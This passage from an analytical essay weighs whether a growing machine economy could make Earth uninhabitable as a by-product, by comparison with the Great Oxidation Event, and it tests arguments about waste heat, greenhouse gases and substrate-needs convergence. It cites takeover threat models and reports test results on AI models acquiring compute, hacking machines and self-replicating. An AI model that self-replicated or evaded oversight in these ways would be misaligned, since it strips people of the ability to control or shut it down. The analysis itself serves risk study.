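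*Selection Principles for Gaia* argues in reply that we should also expect stability if life keeps some "memory" of earlier stages. After a partial collapse, the surviving species carry their adaptations into the next community, so recovery doesn't begin from nothing. In the paper's simulations, this led to larger, more diverse and more stable communities over time. If that is right, life's survival on Earth depended less on luck. But the result comes from a model, so we still don't know how many real planets lost all their life before they became stable.

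Another reply is that survivor bias hides only some kinds of disaster. We exist only because our ancestors survived, and perhaps some other species too, but our existence didn't require trilobites or dinosaurs to survive, so the bias doesn't hide losses like theirs in the same way. The AI argument is about losing one species, humanity, not all life. For that question, gaps in the fossil record and uncertainty about causes are probably bigger problems than survivor bias. The bias still matters for the worst partial extinctions, because the more species a crisis kills, the more likely it would have been to kill our ancestors.

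Survivor bias removes one reason for thinking the danger was low, but it doesn't show that the danger was high. Evidence from other planets could help. *Gaia as Solaris* suggests that we may have to wait until astronomers can check a large sample of planets for life and the conditions it needs. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* proposes looking for life on planets that would be uninhabitable if life didn't regulate them. Finding life on many such planets would make the Gaia hypothesis more plausible. Finding many suitable planets without life would be harder to interpret, because life might have died out there or never begun.

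### Why counting episodes gives no probability

We can't calculate how often by-product extinctions happen, because we know neither how many there have been nor how many chances there were for one to happen. There are none if we count only mass extinctions that organisms have been shown to cause mainly by themselves, and about seven if we count every suspected case, including the oxygen poisoning, the ice that followed it and both Ediacaran losses. Ward counts nearly all the mass extinctions.

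The number of chances is even less certain, because it depends on what counts as a growing population. With seven cases and invented totals for the comparison groups, the results look like this:

| Comparison group | Size | Share that caused an extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Species that spread at some point | 10 million | About 1 in 1.4 million |
| Major groups that spread into new habitats | 1,000 | 0.7% |
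| Organisms that transformed the air or sea worldwide | 10 | 70% |

Measuring by time doesn't solve the problem, because the AI argument is about a century in which something new begins to spread. Seven cases in 2.4 billion years is about one every 340 million years, or a chance of about 1 in 3.4 million for an ordinary century. That average is little help in estimating the risk when something new is spreading.

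The cases aren't a fair sample either. Researchers look for biological causes where many species died, so they are more likely to find harmful expansions than harmless ones. A population that spread without killing anything might leave no sign that prompts a study. Harmful expansions can also be missed, because microbes may have wiped out other microbes many times without leaving a fossil.

Kirchner warned against this kind of tally in the debate over Gaia. He argued that even if most examples pointed one way, the exceptions would make the generalisation a poor guide to how the Earth works, and that it is more useful to ask which mechanisms stabilise the planet and which don't. Mechanisms are also a better guide to the fate of a *Paenibacillus* population than the share of strains that killed themselves. Someone who knows the amount of sugar and buffer in a flask, and the number of cells,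 can often predict whether the population will be alive the next day.

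## What in an AI economy could play the part of oxygen?

Nothing that machine industry releases today closely matches oxygen. A matching by-product would have to spread worldwide, kill people and leave the machines working. Long-lived greenhouse gases are the most plausible candidate among the wastes. Waste heat would qualify only if energy use grew by a factor of hundreds. Using up the oxygen in the air is not a realistic danger, because industry would run out of fuel long before then. The loss of farmland could kill people earlier in industry's growth than heat would, but that is closer to competition than to poisoning.

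### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that if human energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, the heat from it would rival the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) work out what such growth would do to a planet like Earth.

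By their figures, the Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface, or 121,000 terawatts in all (a terawatt is a trillion watts). People use about 20 terawatts, which adds 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have put into the air add about 2.7.

A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If machines release heat equal to a share $q$ of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, the surface warms until it radiates that much more:

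$$\Delta T = T_0\left[(1+q)^{1/4} - 1\right]$$

Here $T_0$ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin or 15 °C. If $q$ is 1%, the warming is 0.7 °C and the economy uses about 1,200 terawatts. That much power is some 60 times present human energy use, and more than 20,000 times the average draw of the world's data centres in 2025, which used roughly 485 terawatt-hours that year. If $q$ is 10%, the warming is 6.9 °C.

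These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warm air, which traps more heat. By a common estimate, each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. If waste heat causes as much warming per watt, the warming is about 1.8 °C at 1% and 18 °C at 10%, though the rule is unreliable for changes that large. Balbi and Lingam also expect their equation to underestimate the warming. When they applied it to industrial regions releasing 1.2 watts per square metre, it gave 0.36 °C, while climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

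They take three danger levels from earlier research. The table shows how much energy use would have to grow to reach each one, without feedbacks, and how long that would take from today:

| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity | 510 times | 315 | 65 |
| 12 °C | Much of the Earth too hot for people | 1,050 times | 350 | 73 |
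| 42 °C | Earth starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 420 | 88 |

With feedbacks, energy use would have to grow about 190-fold to reach 6 °C and 390-fold to reach 12 °C. At 2% growth, the feedbacks make each date only about 50 years earlier. Cutting the heat from each unit of energy to a tenth would delay the dates by about 116 years. When growth is exponential, its rate affects the dates far more than the efficiency of the machines does.

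Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that any economy would keep growing for that long. Balbi and Lingam also mention collapse, slower growth and expansion into space as possible outcomes. Budyko's forecast date has already moved later. At 2% annual growth, which Balbi and Lingam give as the average for the industrial era, heat from human energy use would take about another 440 years to match absorbed sunlight.

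Heat also differs from oxygen because it escapes to space, whereas oxygen stayed in the air unless something reacted with it. If the machines stopped, the planet would cool again, with some delay while the oceans lost their warmth. Hotter surroundings make computers harder to cool, but a rise of 12 °C wouldn't stop them.

### Land and water

A machine economy could avoid some of this heat by using sunlight, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that energy anyway. The extra heat comes from dark panels absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, the added heat is only 30% of the energy collected.

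The saving is smaller with real panels. If a panel turns 20% of the light it absorbs into electricity, each watt requires five watts of light, 30% of which, or 1.5 watts, is extra heat. A nuclear power station that is one-third efficient releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used. Solar power therefore roughly halves the heating in this example.

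The warming from panels also has a limit. If perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, the average temperature would rise by about 27 °C, not counting climate feedbacks. People would have nowhere to grow food long before the panels covered that much.

The world has roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Solar panels covering all of it would generate 640 terawatts, assuming 40 watts of electricity per square metre. That is about 31 times present human energy use, but the heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 °C before feedbacks. At 10% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in 36 years, and would take 65 years to produce enough heat for a 6 °C rise. So if the panels went onto farmland first, famine would come well before deadly heat.

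Cropland covers only about 3% of the Earth's surface, so machines could leave all of it alone and give up little. In the scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, solar panels replace crops because they earn more, which could happen field by field even though the economy could easily spare the land. People would die because they lost land they needed for food, but the machines would profit directly from taking it, whereas the cyanobacteria's gain from poisoning anaerobes was much less direct.

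Water is a more local problem. If an economy releasing 1,200 terawatts of heat relied entirely on evaporating fresh water for cooling, it would need about 16,000 cubic kilometres a year, roughly four times what people now take from rivers, lakes and wells. But evaporated water returns as rain, and coastal plants can use seawater for cooling. Water use could ruin dry regions without making the planet uninhabitable.

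### Could industry use up the oxygen?

Critch's production web story ends with oxygen dwindling from the air, which is one of its least plausible details. The atmosphere holds about $3.7\times10^{19}$ moles of oxygen. Burning fossil fuels used $9.17\times10^{14}$ moles in 2005, according to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. At that rate, the oxygen would last about 40,000 years. The measured decline is even slower, because plants and the ocean have offset part of the loss.

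The fuel would run out long before the oxygen. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, estimate that burning all the fossil fuel people might ever extract, about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, would consume $5.8\times10^{17}$ moles of oxygen, or 1.6% of the atmosphere's total. The carbon dioxide would do great harm long before anyone noticed the missing oxygen. In one of their scenarios, carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million and the world warms by 5.2 °C, while oxygen at sea level falls by less than 1%.

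Killing every plant wouldn't suffocate people either. Keeling and colleagues calculate that if all photosynthesis stopped and all vegetation and soil carbon decayed, oxygen would fall by another 1.2%. The two losses together would affect breathing about as much as moving from sea level to 230 metres. To thin the oxygen at sea level to what it is at 4,000 metres, where some people live permanently, industry would need to remove 39% of the oxygen. That would take 25 times as much fossil fuel as the estimate above.

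*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) discusses a model in which oxygen falls faster and faster, with potentially devastating effects on health. Keeling and colleagues object that the forecast extends a curve fitted to recent measurements, as if fuel use could grow without limit. Their own model, which includes a limit on fuel use, reproduces the measured decline, so there is no sign of a large unknown process using up oxygen.

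Rusting metal doesn't change the result much. In a blast furnace, carbon takes the oxygen out of iron ore, and if the iron later rusts, it takes the same amount of oxygen back from the air:

$$\mathrm{2Fe_2O_3 + 3C \rightarrow 4Fe + 3CO_2}$$

$$\mathrm{4Fe + 3O_2 \rightarrow 2Fe_2O_3}$$

When iron smelted with carbon rusts, it ends up as ore again, so the net effect is the same as burning the carbon. If the carbon comes from coal, the estimate for fossil fuels already covers this loss of oxygen. If electricity separates the iron from its ore instead, the process can release the ore's oxygen into the air, and later rusting only removes that same amount.

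Only ordinary rock holds enough carbon to use up the oxygen. Sedimentary rock contains enough organic carbon to consume about 30 times the oxygen in the air, but Keeling and colleagues note that very little of it has economic value. If the rock were 1% carbon, machines would have to dig up and burn a layer about 120 metres thick over all the world's land to consume the atmosphere's oxygen. Doing that would require a very strong reason to want the carbon or to get rid of the oxygen.

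### Potent greenhouse gases

Some industrial gases trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that "a few hundred megatons" (a few hundred million tonnes) of them would leave people nowhere on Earth to live. People make more than that weight of plastic every year.

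He doesn't name the gases there, but sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest, allows a rough check. Industry uses it in electrical equipment and chip-making. Each part per billion in the air weighs about 26 million tonnes and adds about 0.57 watts per square metre. So 300 million tonnes would add 6.6 watts per square metre and warm the planet by about 5 °C, on the estimate used above for carbon dioxide. Warming of 12 °C would take about 700 million tonnes. A few hundred million tonnes would be catastrophic, but people might still be able to live near the poles.

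Industry now emits roughly 9,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year. At that rate, emitting 300 million tonnes would take over 30,000 years. If emissions grew by 10% a year, it would take about 85 years.

This candidate is the most like oxygen. The gases accumulate, machines could tolerate much of the warming, and a growing economy might accidentally leak the gases. But cyanobacteria couldn't split water without releasing oxygen, whereas factories can capture these gases or use others. A leak also wastes gas that the factory has paid for. Large accidental releases would happen only if an economy kept expanding its use of the gases without containing them.

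### Would machines favour a deadly planet?

Heat, lost farmland and leaking gases would be side effects of growth. The philosopher Forrest Landry has made the stronger claim that selection would push machines towards making the Earth uninhabitable. This argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means machinery that can learn, maintain itself and make its own spare parts. Remmelt Ellen, who has set out the argument in an online essay, reasons as follows:

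1. Parts wear out, so machinery that lasts must run the mines, chemical plants and factories that replace them.
2. Designs and software change over time. Parts whose side effects happen to help produce more such parts become more common.
3. Hardware needs different conditions from human bodies.
4. No control system can detect and correct all these side effects, and the ones it misses are free to spread.
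5. The side effects add up until people can no longer survive.

Ellen argues that people who hold back the machines' reproduction for their own benefit are, in evolutionary terms, the parasites. He compares the error-correcting system they would build in to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and he expects selection to remove it. Landry estimates that machines could cause extinction across whole ecosystems in under 500 years. Ellen contrasts this with the 3.7 billion years between the first life and the start of a mass extinction caused by humans. He argues, among other things, that machines can reuse existing software and that factories can make new parts in days or months, while people take decades to reproduce. These are reasons to expect machines to change faster than living things, but they don't support 500 years or any other specific figure.

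The introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts, claims that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle". If so, the only safe course would be never to build one. But the argument proves impossibility only if every step holds in all cases.

The third step, about what hardware needs, is weaker than it looks. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, says that silicon-based materials generally react at 500 to 3,000 °C, while the chemistry of life works at much lower temperatures. It also says that machines would do better without oxygen, which rusts them, and don't need water as living things do. But it acknowledges in a footnote that hardware needs heat only during manufacture and runs more efficiently in the cold. Factories can confine that heat, as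 steelworks already do when they melt metal.

Enclosing a space also takes far fewer resources than changing the atmosphere. A factory hall of a million cubic metres contains about 280 tonnes of oxygen, and the atmosphere contains about four trillion times as much. Machines could keep the air around them dry and free of oxygen by sealing the hall and filling it with nitrogen.

Another reason selection wouldn't favour changing the planet is that if one group of machines spent resources removing oxygen from the air, its competitors would benefit just as much without spending any. The same problem explains why bacteria poison their own flasks. A group that dried only its own factory would keep the whole benefit, so selection among competing machines should favour local improvements unless changing the planet takes no extra resources.

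The argument is more plausible if machines only have to tolerate a deadly planet, as cyanobacteria tolerated oxygen, and don't need one. But extinction is then no longer inevitable. It depends on how much waste the machines produce, which brings the question back to the amounts of heat, land and gas.

### Can anything hold the machines back?

The rest of the argument depends on the fourth step, that control must fail. One reader of Ellen's essay objected that copies of an AI could constantly check one another and shut down any that had changed. An aligned AI could also keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. Ellen replied that methods for correcting errors in stored data don't extend to complicated faults, such as unexpected interactions across a network of factories. He added that, according to the argument, an AI that reliably protects people can't last.

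Ellen is right that error checking in software doesn't guarantee a safe environment. But someone monitoring the air doesn't need to predict every interaction between factories. Thermometers and gas sensors would reveal rising heat or falling oxygen, whatever the cause. Ellen grants that temperature and pressure can be measured, but says the danger lies in "innumerable other conditions" too subtle to control. He doesn't identify any that would be both lethal worldwide and impossible to detect in time, so this part of his argument is hard to test.

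*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science showing that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. According to the summary, engineers can still prove things about particular programs, but nobody could restrict an AGI to programs of that kind. Even if nobody could, the theorem doesn't show that the programs an AGI actually runs will make the planet uninhabitable.

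The summary also claims that any barrier between machines and living things would have to work perfectly forever, because a single gap would let the machines consume everything. A barrier with a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year has about a 61% chance of lasting 500 years ($0.999^{500}$), and it will certainly fail eventually. But if its keepers halve the yearly risk every century, the chance that it never fails is about 82%, so needing to last forever doesn't by itself make failure certain. And a single gap would let the machines consume everything only if the breach spread too fast for anyone to repair it.

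According to the summary, an AGI would have no reason to keep temperature and other conditions within safe limits, since people would have nothing to offer it in exchange. This is a claim about what the AGI would want, so it can't show that protection is impossible. One commenter similarly objected that this restates the familiar alignment problem, that an AI won't care about people unless someone makes it care. Landry's argument gives another reason to worry about that problem, but doesn't prove that it can't be solved.

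### Does extinction require intent?

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND reached a very different conclusion in their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, looking at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. As Vermeer recounts in Scientific American, they judged that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so to cause extinction an AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

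The team still considered disease a plausible extinction threat, and potent greenhouse gases a real one. But it found that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's statement that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

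So the study treats intent as necessary only for the routes it examined. Vermeer explains that his team asked whether an AI's attempt to kill everyone could succeed, not whether an AI would make one. A study of attempts can show that deliberate extinction is difficult, but it provides much less evidence about whether extinction could happen without an attempt.

The team did consider one unintended by-product, ordinary climate change. Vermeer says that if AI sped it up, people could still survive by moving, if necessary to the poles. That counts against a machine economy causing extinction through carbon dioxide alone. Neither his article nor The Sociable's summary mentions waste heat, the loss of farmland or the gradual removal of oxygen.

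According to The Sociable, the report rules out accidental releases of potent greenhouse gases on that scale because someone would have to hide them from human observers. Hiding them is necessary only if people who noticed could stop them. In Critch's story, people do notice, but by then they can't shut the factories down.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI could take control without first killing nearly everyone, and then cause extinction by any method and at any speed. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. A commenter objected that this argument changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone.

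The example shows that control can change hands with few deaths, though one wartime surrender is weak evidence of how easily an AI could gain power over the whole world. Losing control would raise the risk of by-product extinction mainly by giving slow harms time to build up. Waste heat that takes three centuries to become deadly is a serious worry only if people can no longer limit energy use. Even then, people would die out only if the machines kept growing for all that time and did nothing to keep part of the Earth habitable.

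## Does the comparison carry over from microbes to machines?

The comparison carries over only in part. Microbes and machine industry can both grow, release waste and harm bystanders. But unlike anaerobes, people can see a danger coming, and the AI industry still needs human workers, whereas cyanobacteria didn't depend on anaerobes. In other ways humanity is worse off, because people reproduce slowly and have few places to hide that machines couldn't reach.

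### How an argument from analogy works

Someone arguing from analogy notes that two things are alike in some ways and infers that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the Sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does. He concluded that they might also have life.

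Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy, because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of the same length do too.

The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the inferred feature. She also rejected an analogy if researchers had found that the second case lacked something essential to the first. For example, physicists once developed a theory of heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, so Hesse thought the comparison failed once physicists discovered that this isn't true of heat.

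Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, finds these rules slightly too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in a dozen other ways. He was right, although he knew of no cause that linked those similarities to the attraction. Bartha instead requires a clear connection, causal or not, between the shared features and the inferred one in the known case, and no critical difference that would break this connection in the new one.

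Some differences between two cases strengthen an argument that compares them. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. The argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, the oxygen comparison could understate the risk from machines if they differ from cyanobacteria in ways that make them more dangerous.

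During the Great Oxidation Event, cyanobacteria released waste oxygen faster than rocks and gases removed it, they tolerated it better than their neighbours did, and nothing stopped them. The comparison carries over to a machine economy if the economy would meet the same three conditions. The difference between living microbes and metal machines matters only if it changes one of them.

### Possible or probable?

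One sound case proves that something can happen, but it doesn't tell us how likely it is to happen again. Let $p$ be the chance that a growing population can cause extinction as a by-product at all, and $f$ the chance that a machine economy would do so if it can. The risk is then

$$P = p\,f$$

Suppose a sceptic starts with $p$ at 80%, and a well-documented extinction raises it to 100%. If $f$ is 10%, the risk rises from 8% to 10%. If $f$ is 0.01%, it rises from 0.008% to 0.01%. In both cases the precedent increases the risk by a quarter, but the final risks differ by a factor of 1,000. The precedent can change $f$ only if machines resemble the microbes in the ways that led to the extinction.

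The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible" that people often confuse. A plausible claim may be fairly probable, or it may merely deserve further investigation. Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* defends analogy mainly as a way to show that a claim is plausible in the second sense. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks an analogy can make a conclusion plausible but can never give it much support.

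More analogies help if they support the same conclusion. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects dozens, but those in its opening section are mostly conquests and seizures of power, such as Pizarro's defeat of the Inca Empire. These may support the claim that a more capable AI could take control, but they don't support the claim that industrial growth would kill people by accident, because Pizarro meant to conquer the Incas.

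An analogy can also be useful without supporting a prediction. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones. The oxygen case works well as a conceptual analogy because it draws attention to waste that builds up unnoticed while something else absorbs it.

### Do AI systems reproduce?

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants survive or spread. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI systems will evolve because they meet these conditions, as do organisms, legal systems and car designs. Developers make many different systems and reuse what works, and the features that succeed in competition become common.

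But car designs meet the same conditions, even though cars don't build other cars. A car design spreads because people choose to manufacture and buy it, and people can also recall or ban it. So the conditions show that AI designs can evolve, but not that AI systems can multiply on their own, as cyanobacteria did, even when people want to stop them.

Human choice is only a partial safeguard, because people may choose systems that harm others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers. If this makes the company more profitable, other companies have a reason to buy the same system, and its behaviour spreads even if most people dislike it.

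How fast a trait spreads depends partly on how accurately it passes from one generation to the next. Animal breeders use the equation

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is how far the selected parents exceed the average for some trait, $h^2$ is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit, and $R$ is the resulting change in the average. If the parents are 10 points above the average and the offspring inherit all of the advantage, the average rises by 10 points. If they inherit a fifth of it, the average rises by 2. Software can be close to the first case, because a copy is normally exact. Companies are probably closer to the second, because a new company imitates only some of a successful rival's habits.

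AI systems can also pass on improvements they acquire during use, which animals mostly can't do through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how this kind of inheritance changes the speed of adaptation. It mentions programs that use AI to propose, test and keep improved versions of AI agents, and a debate about whether people will continue to direct this process.

Whether an AI model can copy itself without help is a separate question. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, gives results for 11 tests of the skills this would take, including passing identity checks, buying computing power and copying a model onto new machines. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

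These figures come from simplified tests in controlled settings, with simulated versions of some outside services, so they don't mean that the models could copy themselves in the real world 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. A real attempt would have to get through every stage. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, its chance of completing all four would be $0.6^4$, or about 13%, and it would also have to avoid detection throughout. The AI Security Institute says that even success at every separate task wouldn't guarantee success at the whole sequence.

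More recent models have gone further. In a Palisade Research experiment described in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), AI models broke into computers and copied themselves, and the copies continued the attack. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI spreading by itself.

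Each time a cyanobacterium divides, it makes another cell that releases oxygen, but a model that copied itself freely onto existing computers would not add any computers. To heat the planet or cover its farmland, AI systems would need to multiply mines, power stations and chip factories as well as software.

A machine economy could do that without evolving. One company with no rivals and a fixed design could keep building factories, and its waste would be just as harmful. Selection matters more for whether restraint lasts. If companies that control their waste grow more slowly, the others will make up a larger share of the economy each year, as the fast strain of bacteria did in the flask.

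### Does foresight lead to restraint?

Cyanobacteria couldn't predict what oxygen would do, and couldn't have stopped making it if they had, but people can predict the effects of what they make and stop making it. In 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and production later fell steeply. An advanced AI could probably predict such harms better than people can.

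But a company can foresee a disaster and still have a reason to contribute to it. Imagine 1,000 companies that can each save $1 million by releasing some waste. Each release causes $100 million of damage, which all the companies share equally. A company's own waste costs it $100,000, so it gains $900,000 by releasing it. If they all release their waste, each saves $1 million but suffers $100 million of damage. Knowing this in advance doesn't change which choice is most profitable for each company, but a binding agreement or a tax on waste could.

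Such an agreement might not protect people from machines. Companies run by people have owners and workers who breathe the air, so they can benefit from a joint limit. If waste heat killed people but left computers working, the machines might lose nothing. They could then cooperate perfectly and still release the heat, unless they cared about people or people could make them stop.

In 2023 comments on Remmelt Ellen's essay *The Control Problem*, Mitchell Porter argued that machines could learn restraint. The essay defended substrate-needs convergence, the idea that selection would push machines towards making the Earth uninhabitable. Porter pointed out that parents can toilet-train a child, so an individual AI might also learn not to foul its surroundings. He added that India's Hindu majority has long refused to eat cattle, which suggests that a whole society can protect a weaker species for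 generations.

Ellen replied that children depend on their parents and do only local damage. He also noted that cattle and people need almost the same conditions. This is a strong objection, because people can spare cattle without giving up a climate that suits them, whereas machines might have to give up land or energy to spare people. Another commenter suggested that sacred cows help poor families, who can graze them on other people's land. If so, the custom may have lasted partly because it was useful.

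The examples don't show that machines would restrain themselves, but Porter's argument didn't require that. He agreed that machines' physical needs would put pressure on their behaviour, but disputed Ellen's claim that this pressure must eventually override restraint. Ellen cited climate change as a case where people understand a danger but can't simply instruct one another to stop contributing to it. Together, the ozone agreement and climate change suggest that foresight sometimes leads to restraint, especially when the necessary change is cheap.

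### What if machines still need people?

Today's AI industry needs people in order to grow, whereas cyanobacteria could grow without the anaerobes they poisoned. People build the industry's factories, mine its metals, repair its equipment and pay for its products. If pollution killed enough people, the industry would stop growing and start to break down.

This protection lasts only as long as people do essential work. Suppose that all the people have gone and $M$ is the number of machines left:

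$$\frac{dM}{dt} = (g\,a - d)\,M$$

Suppose the industry could build new machines at a rate $g$ with human help, could manage a share $a$ of that output alone, and loses machines to wear at a rate $d$. The number of machines keeps growing only if $a$ is greater than $d/g$. If $g$ is 15% a year and $d$ is 5%, the industry must manage more than a third of its usual output without people.

The value of $a$ can differ greatly from the share of jobs that machines can do. If an industry has 100 essential steps and people do one of them, the industry stops when those people die, so $a$ is zero even though machines do 99% of the steps. Automating the last step could raise $a$ from zero to nearly one. People might therefore remain necessary until very late, then quite suddenly lose the protection that being necessary gives them.

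Machines might also need only a few people. If an industry relied on a million technicians, that would be a practical reason to keep about one person in 8,000 alive. Even if machines depended on people completely, people wouldn't necessarily be safe. The *Paenibacillus* bacteria depended on the liquid they lived in, but they still made it too acidic to survive in.

Porter raised a more hopeful kind of dependence, symbiosis, in which two species live closely together and often both benefit. The energy-releasing structures in human cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Ellen answered that machines would outperform people at every task and so would gain nothing from a partnership with them. He added that we can't tell from partnerships between living things whether living things and machines would form them.

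That reply also weakens the oxygen comparison. Porter had compared machines displacing people to oxygen-using life, which is believed to have wiped out most anaerobes, and Ellen agreed that this was a good summary. If we can learn little about machines from relations between organisms, we can also learn little about them from the fate of the anaerobes. Ellen would need a reason to accept the precedent for displacement and reject the one for partnership.

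James Lovelock, who helped develop the Gaia hypothesis, thought that machines would need living things for a different reason. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted electronic beings that would design themselves and think far faster than people. He expected them to keep the planet cool because extreme heat would threaten them too, and to preserve organic life because it helps regulate the climate.

Machines would have some reason to prevent extreme heat, but computers could keep working on an Earth too hot for people. Machines could also keep the planet cool without people, by reflecting sunlight with mirrors or preserving forests and plankton, just as Daisyworld could keep a stable temperature after losing its white daisies.

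### Could the machines leave Earth?

Porter also suggested that machines wouldn't need to take over the Earth, because they would have the rest of the solar system. Cyanobacteria could live only on Earth, but machines don't need air or farmland, so they could use sunlight and minerals in places where people can't live without elaborate protection.

Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might go, but those that stayed would keep the mines and factories already here, wouldn't have to spend resources on leaving, and could continue to multiply. In Ellen's view, people would survive only if nearly every machine showed restraint.

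He is right that if most machines left, the rest would still be a danger. But unlike rabbits, machines could enforce a rule against taking over the Earth. If most of them supported the rule, they could stop the few that broke it. People could do the same as long as they kept enough control. Protection would then depend on whether someone could enforce the rule for a very long time.

Porter proposed making that protection reliable by using many safeguards, so that it would fail only if they all failed at once. Ellen accepted that this works for stable systems such as aircraft software, but not for machines that keep learning and changing. The risk also depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If each of three has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a million. If a single fault has a one in 1,000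 chance of disabling all three that year, the risk is about 1,000 times greater. A change in the machines' own design could be such a fault.

Porter concluded that Ellen had described a plausible scenario but not an inevitable one. Like the oxygen precedent, the argument gives a reason to investigate a danger but doesn't show how likely that danger is.

### Two generations to adapt

Microbes had far more generations to adapt than people would have. If they divided once a day, they would have gone through about 36 billion generations in 100 million years. Fifty years is about two human generations, so people couldn't evolve to tolerate a much hotter planet in that time.

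But people adapt mainly by changing what they do and build, which doesn't require a new generation. They can install air conditioning within weeks or pass a law within a year. A better measure compares the time between a clear warning and serious harm with the time needed to respond.

Fast growth could make the warning period short. If energy use grew by 10% a year from its present level, waste heat would take about 46 years to cause the first degree of warming, ignoring climate feedbacks, but only 19 more to cause the next five. At 2% growth, those five degrees would take about 92 years.

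Nineteen years might be enough to change course, but global carbon dioxide emissions were higher 30 years after governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992. A machine economy might be easier to slow down if it relied on a few factories or suppliers, and harder if everyone depended on it for food and electricity.

### Where could people survive?

Anaerobes kept living in most of the deep sea and the mud beneath it, refuges that nobody had to build or maintain. A refuge for people would need breathable air, clean water, food, a tolerable temperature and enough people for the group to last.

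Air would probably be the least of these problems, and some places near the poles might stay cool enough to live in. If people lost their farmland, they could grow food indoors under electric light. An adult eats about 2,400 kilocalories a day, or an average of 116 watts. If crops turned 1% of the electricity into food energy, each person would need about 12 kilowatts. A refuge for 10,000 people would use about 120 megawatts for food, less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy people use today.

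A refuge would need little energy compared with the machine economy around it. Maintaining it would be harder than powering it, because lamps, pumps and filters wear out and replacing them takes an industry. The people inside would need to make spare parts or trade for them, and they might have little to offer that machines could use.

Cyanobacteria needed light, so they also couldn't follow anaerobes into the dark. Machines can work in the dark, in extreme cold and under the sea, so they could spread into almost any refuge people found. A refuge would protect people from a machine economy's heat, but not necessarily from its demand for land and metal.

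If people survived in refuges, humanity would avoid extinction but could still suffer a catastrophe. If 10,000 of eight billion people survived, that would be about one in 800,000.

### Are humans a better precedent than bacteria?

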